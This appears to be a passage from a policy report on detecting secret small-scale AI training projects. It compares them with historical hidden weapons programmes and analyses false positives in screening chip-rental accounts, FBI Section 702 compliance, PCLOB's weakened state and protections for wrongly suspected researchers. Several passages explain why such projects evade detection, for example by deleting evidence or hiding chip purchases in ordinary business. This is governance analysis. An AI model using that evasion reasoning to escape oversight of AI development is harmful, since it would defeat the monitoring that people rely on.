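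Secrecy also hindered the cult's work. Because it could not advertise for experts, it put a virologist in charge of growing bacteria, and he failed repeatedly. Danzig told an audience in 2011 that biology takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Adapting a published AI model is probably more like following a recipe, since the code and instructions are public and a developer can test the result within minutes. Inventing a new training method would take more hands-on experience, which a closed group struggles to acquire.

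### How a small AI project compares

The comparison excludes the false alarm of 2002 because no programme existed. "Time" means the approximate period from the start of the work until outsiders understood it.

| Programme | Staff | Materials | Facilities | Foreign suppliers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Kibar | No public figure; included North Korean advisers | Graphite, uranium fuel | A reactor with pumps and pipes to a river | North Korea | 6 years from the start of construction |
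| Iraq before 1991 | Thousands | Uranium, large magnets | Specialised plants at several sites | Many companies, often unaware of the purpose | 10 years |
| Biopreparat | 25,000 | Dangerous microbes | Dozens of institutes and factories | Not central to its discovery | 15 years |
| Aum Shinrikyo | About a dozen at the core, 100 at the chemical plant | Industrial chemicals, bacteria | Laboratories and a plant on its own land | Sellers in several countries | 5 years |
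| Small AI project | About five | Sixteen chips, public data | One room or a rented rack | A chip seller or cloud provider | The run itself may last 6 months |

The weapons programmes in Syria and Iraq needed plants that had few other uses. Syria's Al Kibar reactor would have produced about 25 megawatts of heat, more than a thousand times the power that sixteen H100s draw. Only North Korea had built a reactor of that type in the previous 35 years. Once analysts had seen the inside, they could identify the type of reactor and its supplier, whereas a photograph of two AI servers would show only that someone owned them.

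Physical programmes also have accidents that outsiders notice. The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk killed people, and Aum's neighbours could smell the fumes when its production went wrong. A failed training run harms nobody nearby, and the team can delete the evidence in minutes. Syria, by contrast, spent weeks demolishing the remains of its reactor, and the demolition exposed concrete structures that confirmed the building had been one.

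Aum's purchases show how easily a legitimate business can hide a small purchase. According to Japanese press reports cited by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the cult paid foreign companies more than $400 million over three years, about $300 million of it to a Taiwanese firm for computers and parts. Aum ran computer shops, so it had a good reason to import them. It could have added half a million dollars' worth of AI chips without noticeably changing the total.

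The greatest difference is time. The shortest time outsiders took to understand a real programme was five years, in Aum's case, which is ten times the length of a six-month training run. American agencies took about two years to go from identifying the right region of Syria to proving that a reactor was there. At that pace, a small AI project would have finished its model and perhaps three more before anyone was sure what it was doing.

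An agency searching for a hidden AI project has two advantages over those that searched for these weapons programmes. Most of an AI project exists as computer files, so one successful intrusion could copy the equivalent of the Al Kibar photographs, the design and the operating log together. There is also far more data to collect on any group today, though much more of it is encrypted. The weapons cases all date from before cloud computing became routine, and most from before people carried smartphones.

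### Programmes missing from the record

Historians can study only the programmes that somebody eventually found or admitted to, so they cannot tell from these cases how often states find what they are looking for. The public record could look the same whether states had found five hidden programmes out of six or five out of fifty.

The missing programmes are also unlikely to resemble the known ones, because the record is thinnest for small groups, which matter most here. Large programmes leave ruins, documents and thousands of former employees, any of whom may talk decades later. A group of five that failed to make a weapon and disbanded would leave almost nothing. Aum's biological work became known largely because its chemical work killed people. Without the subway attack, the police might never have tested the samples they took in 1993.

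Secrecy makes the public record understate the successes of interception, because agencies rarely publicise a method that still works. The United States began the Venona project in 1943 and used it to decipher Soviet messages that exposed spies in the American atomic bomb programme, but did not release the messages until 1995. An intercept may have revealed some hidden weapons programme that quiet diplomacy then ended, with nothing published. The officials who described Syria's Al Kibar reactor refused to discuss sources, so interception may have contributed more there than anyone has said. Official inquiries add to the bias, since governments usually order them after failures.

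False alarms can also be missing from the public record. The mistake about Iraq is known in detail because the United States invaded the country, searched it and then investigated its own agencies. An agency that wrongly suspects five programmers in Tallinn will probably never search their office or publish its reasoning, and may keep them on a watchlist for years without learning that it was wrong.

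## Checking leads and limiting wrongful surveillance

Even a good method of searching for something rare will produce many false suspicions. Suppose an agency screens a million accounts that rent AI chips, ten of which belong to hidden projects. Its screen catches 90% of hidden projects and wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent accounts. These figures are invented and probably generous, since nobody has published a test of such a screen.

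### Ten projects among a million accounts

The screen finds nine of the ten projects. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,990 accounts, or about 1,000. The chance that a flagged account belongs to a hidden project is therefore:

9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

If an analyst needed two working days to look into each account, the whole list would take about nine years of one person's time.

A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's. The table shows the results when the agency applies different second checks to the accounts already flagged.

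| Method | Hidden projects left | Innocent accounts left | Chance that a flagged account is a hidden project |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Adding an equally good independent check | 8 | 1 | 89% |
| Adding a weaker independent check, which catches 80% and wrongly flags 5% | 7 | 50 | 13% |
| Adding an equally good check that repeats 300 of the first one's mistakes | 8 | 301 | 2.6% |

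The last row shows the most realistic danger. Suppose the first check is for steady chip use in billing records and the second is for steady power draw. A firm that adapts published models for its customers will trigger both, because both measure the same activity. An analyst who sees two matching results may feel almost certain of the lead, although the chance that it is correct is about one in 38. Evidence of a different kind, such as a researcher's sudden departure from a laboratory, is more likely to be independent. Reports from two allied agencies are not independent if both agencies got their information from the same chip dealer.

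The agency also doesn't know how many hidden projects exist. If there were only one, the agency would have slightly less than an even chance of being right about an account flagged by both of two good independent checks. If there were none, the first check would still wrongly flag 1,000 accounts.

### From a flag to an intrusive search

Before collecting more, analysts should list the innocent explanations. The Tallinn team might be rendering films or adapting a model for paying customers, or an intruder might be using its account. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who wrote about errors in analysis, advised comparing each piece of evidence with every explanation at once. Six months' rent for sixteen chips fits all three, so it does little to distinguish them. A list of satisfied customers would point to an ordinary business, while short jobs of growing size followed by a very long one would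 suggest that somebody was training a new model. This method guards against the mistake CIA analysts made when they dismissed the innocent explanation for Iraq's aluminium tubes as a cover story.

American intelligence reports are supposed to state how likely a judgement is separately from how confident the analysts are in its basis. A directive from the Director of National Intelligence defines the words for likelihood as percentages. "Very likely" means 80% to 95%, and the lowest phrase, "almost no chance", means 1% to 5%. An account flagged by only the first check would have less than a 1% chance of belonging to a hidden project, which is below the scale. An account flagged by two independent checks would be "very likely" to belong to one, but the analysts should have low confidence in that figure if they guessed the checks' error rates.

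Executive Order 14086, which limits American signals intelligence, requires agencies to consider less intrusive sources and keep collection proportionate to its purpose. For the Tallinn team, it would be sensible to check company registers and research papers first, then account records, then messages, and only then break into a laptop. The agency should also decide in advance what finding would end the inquiry, because otherwise each inconclusive result becomes a reason to look further.

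The FBI would probably first open an assessment, its term for an early inquiry, on the three Americans in Ohio. GAO (2026), Congress's auditor, found that the FBI relies on its staff to report their own violations of the rules for assessments. The FBI acknowledged that this probably undercounts violations but had not examined whether other tools could find them. The Justice Department audits a sample of national security assessments at each field office only about every four years.

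### The record of FBI searches

The FBI's searches for Americans in Section 702 data provide the fullest public evidence of how well an agency follows such rules. Each search must aim to find foreign intelligence, rest on specific facts that make success reasonably likely, and avoid retrieving unnecessary information.

According to the Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), reviewers found no significant problems in the programme's first years. From about 2016 they found many more improper searches, which often happened because FBI staff fundamentally misunderstood the rule. In 2018 the surveillance court held that the FBI's procedures, as its staff applied them, violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment. Serious violations continued in 2020 and 2021. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) lists baseless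 searches for protesters of different political views, members of Congress, journalists and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

Many violations came from batch jobs, in which one justification covers a whole list of search terms. Investigators looking for AI projects would use batch jobs heavily, for instance to look up all 400 contacts of the chip dealer in Riga. Each name has to meet the standard separately, and having once written to a chip dealer would be a weak justification for searching most of them. The FBI has required a lawyer's approval for every batch since 2023.

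Until an earlier reform in 2021, agents' searches included Section 702 data by default. Agents now have to choose to include it. Searches about Americans fell from 3.17 million in the first half of 2021 to 223,041 in the second half, according to PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). The comparison exaggerates the reform's effect, because one user's batches of searches about possible victims of Russian hacking made up almost all of the earlier total. Under a newer counting method, the number fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025.

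The 2024 Act also made the Justice Department audit every search that the FBI identifies as being about a US person. In the first year, 98.66% complied with the rules and 99.3% met the basic standard for a search. Most violations were administrative mistakes, such as typing errors. DOJ OIG still declined to conclude that the problem was over, because it had only one year of data and the FBI had a long history of violations. It also found that the FBI's internal audit office consistently had more than a dozen vacancies.

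These audits missed some searches. In August 2024, Justice Department officials learned that the FBI had a filter that could pick out particular people's messages from search results. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describes it as a drop-down menu that nobody had originally regarded as a separate search. The Brennan Center says the FBI did not count these uses, record reasons for them or obtain approval, so the true total for 2024 is probably unknowable. PCLOB considers the privacy risk minimal, because the filter nearly always showed agents material that their original search had already found. That is a fair point about how much extra material agents saw, but the objection about the statistics remains, because auditors can't assess searches that nobody recorded.

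The dispute has since widened to include tools that agencies use to sort the raw data. The American Prospect (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the surveillance court objected to these tools when it renewed the programme on 17 March 2026. According to press accounts cited by the Brennan Center, the FBI, NSA and CIA all had such tools. Senator Ron Wyden, who sits on the intelligence committee and has presumably read the ruling, speaks of "major compliance problems" in *Wyden Statement on Revelation of Major Compliance Problems*.

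The ruling is still secret. The government's 180-day period for reviewing it ended on 13 September, according to VPNLab.io (2026). Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff say withholding it is illegal, and on 24 November EPIC, a privacy group, sued for its release. Until the ruling is public, outsiders should treat the low totals for 2025 as incomplete.

Justice Department officials told PCLOB that the paperwork, repeated audits and fear of discipline that come with stricter rules may also discourage agents from making proper searches. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

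PCLOB reports that the NSA followed its targeting rules at least 99.82% of the time from 2021 to 2024. Those rules concern whether a target is a foreigner abroad and whether the agency has a valid intelligence purpose, so high compliance doesn't show that its suspicions are correct. An agency could follow the rules perfectly while investigating 1,000 innocent foreign chip renters.

### An oversight board with one member

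The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) should have five members and needs three for a quorum. President Trump removed its three Democratic members in January 2025. Two of them sued, and a trial judge ruled for them that May, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold. The legal fight continued into late 2026, when James (2026) warned in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* that it could affect other agencies.

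By April 2026 the board had one remaining member, Beth Williams, whom Trump had appointed to a government post in his first term. Its 2026 study of Section 702 is therefore a staff report, issued without a vote by a quorum. Staff could publish it because a full board had approved the project in December 2024. *Wyden Calls for Reforms to FISA Section 702*, from the senator's office, treats it as Williams's work. The report contains useful figures but lacks the dissents that members of different parties have added to the board's past work. The board would also have difficulty reviewing a new programme to search for AI projects, because it generally needs a quorum to open an inquiry.

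The board's condition matters in Europe because of the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which lets companies send personal data from the EU to certified American firms. The European Commission approved the framework in July 2023, relying on Executive Order 14086 and on the board's oversight. The order lets people in certain countries complain about American surveillance. The Tallinn engineer could do so through Estonia's data protection authority without proving that anyone had spied on them. An official at ODNI would investigate, and the engineer could then go to a special tribunal, the Data Protection Review Court. The court can order agencies to delete data, but its reply to the engineer would be the same whether or not it had found a violation.

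Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision. The court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025, finding the review tribunal sufficiently independent. It assessed the American system as it stood in 2023, so the later removals from the oversight board did not affect the result. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice in October, and the framework stays in force unless that court annuls it or the Commission withdraws it. Annulment would give European start-ups a reason to move to European cloud companies, where American agencies would have less power to compel disclosure.

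### Ordinary researchers as suspects

Civil-liberties groups have a strong objection to any broad search for small projects. An agency can find the few secret developers only by examining the many students, start-ups and academics who use the same tools. In the example above, the agency examines a million accounts and investigates more than 100 innocent customers for each real project it finds. Even the secret developers it finds may have broken no law.

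Researchers who know this may also avoid foreign colleagues, stop publishing code or leave a sensitive subject. That would harm science and make the search harder, because open publication helps an agency recognise ordinary work.

A recent change makes the objection more pressing. Before the 2024 Act, FBI policy generally required advance approval for searches about people or groups with ties to American universities. Congress wrote similar protections for politicians, journalists and religious groups into law but left out academics, and the FBI then dropped its own rule for academics, according to PCLOB. A lawyer or supervisor still has to approve a search about an American professor, but academic work no longer makes the search sensitive. Searches in the remaining sensitive categories rose from 220 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI attributed this to operational need and to staff becoming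 more familiar with the rules.

Supporters of a search can reply that an agency could wait for a narrow trigger instead of starting with everyone. The trigger might be stolen model weights, a false name on a large chip order or a credible warning from a former team member. The agency could then look only at account records, and get a court's approval before reading messages. If a trigger reduced the million accounts to 1,000 and still included nine of the ten projects, a check with the same error rates would leave about eight true leads and one false one.

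This answer is persuasive for projects that produce a trigger, but a careful team of friends may never produce one. The agency would then have to accept missing the team or widen its search. Court approval is also limited. The surveillance court does not approve individual Section 702 targets, and it cannot issue an individual FISA order against a private team with no link to a foreign power. A workable safeguard would need a new kind of order, with a standard that a judge could apply to a private AI project and that weak evidence would not meet.

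Such an order would achieve little if agencies could buy the same information. The civil society groups that oppose a quick renewal of Section 702 also want Congress to stop the government from buying personal data from brokers without a court order, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. The groups' proposed warrant rule would not protect the engineer in Tallinn.

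### Trade secrets

*FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, an official U.S. fact sheet, lists emerging technology among the topics on which Section 702 surveillance contributes to the FBI's technical reporting. An agency checking a suspected AI project may have to read its training method, which could be worth more to a competitor than the finished model.

American rules forbid stealing such secrets to help American companies, and in 2015 the United States and China each promised not to hack for that purpose. It can still be hard to keep security work separate from business interests. In 1995 the *Baltimore Sun* reported that the NSA had intercepted calls and faxes between the European aircraft maker Airbus and Saudi officials. The intercepts revealed bribes, and American officials used this information while promoting Boeing and McDonnell Douglas, which won the $6 billion contract. The government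 could say that it was fighting corruption, but American firms also benefited.

In AI, checking a lead might leak the project's methods to its competitors. Few government analysts could judge an unfamiliar training method, and many of the people who could do so work for those competitors. An engineer at an American laboratory who was shown the code could hardly forget a good idea in it. Agencies could reduce this risk by employing their own specialists, barring them from commercial AI work for a time after they leave, and reporting only what a project can do. Policymakers may need to know that sixteen chips are enough to train a dangerous model, but they rarely need to know the training method.

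### Evidence that an agency cannot show

Suppose the agency becomes confident that the Tallinn team is training a model with stolen weights, but only because it has read files on the engineer's laptop. Showing Estonia the files could let the team discover how the agency got in, but without them Estonia would have to trust an agency that may have broken Estonian law to get them. The same problem would arise under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in which credible information can lead to an inspection.

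The best solution is to use the secret evidence only to tell others where to look. After American officials gave international nuclear inspectors their intelligence on Syria's Al Kibar site in 2008, the inspectors visited and found uranium particles. In 2011 they concluded, partly from their own samples, that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor, although Syria had removed most of the evidence. An inspector who visited an AI project could examine its training logs and compare its weights with the stolen ones. This works only if the team hasn't deleted those files, which would take far less time than removing a reactor.

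The choice is harder in criminal courts, where an American judge can let prosecutors replace secret documents with a summary but must protect the defendant's ability to answer the case. Some investigators have avoided the problem by finding the same evidence again through an ordinary method and not mentioning the original source. Reuters reported in 2013 that the Drug Enforcement Administration trained agents to do this. The practice protects the source but prevents the defence from challenging how the investigation began. ODNI counted only six criminal proceedings in 2025 in which the government gave notice that it intended to use certain kinds of FISA evidence, so judges and defendants seldom get to test such evidence.

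### Safeguards and people wrongly flagged

No single safeguard covers both bad evidence and bad conduct.

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent kinds of evidence before anyone reads messages | Suspicion based on a pattern that many businesses share | Both kinds may share an unnoticed error |
| A court order for each target | Intrusion based on a guess | The judge usually hears only the government's side |
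| A written reason and prior approval for each search | Careless or curious searches of stored data | Staff may use a tool that nobody counts as a search |
| Outside auditors with access to complete logs | Repeated or concealed violations | They usually arrive after the harm |
| Limits on who sees technical details | Use of trade secrets by competitors | Specialists remember what they have read |
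| An expiry date for each suspicion | Years on a watchlist without new evidence | Staff may renew entries automatically |
| A complaints body that can order deletion | Continued use of unlawfully collected data | Most targets never learn that they have reason to complain |

Independent evidence would reduce false alarms the most, while an expiry date would most help people whom the agency never manages to clear. Searching existing data can also clear an innocent person. ODNI gives the example of a traveller who shares a terrorist's name and whom a search shows to be somebody else. Similarly, the Tallinn company's public accounts might show that it makes animated films.

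Once an agency has ruled someone out, it should delete what it collected and correct every report that named them. It may need to keep a short note of the result, or the same chip rental could trigger the same inquiry a year later. It should also send the correction to any organisation that received the person's name. A cloud provider that received an order may quietly close the customer's account, and a foreign agency may refuse them a visa long after the suspicion has gone.

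People who are wrongly surveilled can rarely correct the error unless they know about the surveillance. Germany generally requires its intelligence agencies to notify individuals whose communications they targeted, once doing so would no longer endanger the purpose of the surveillance. The United States has no comparable general rule for surveillance under Section 702. If it adopted one, an engineer in Tallinn who had been wrongly surveilled might be notified a few years later, and could then ask who else had received the information.
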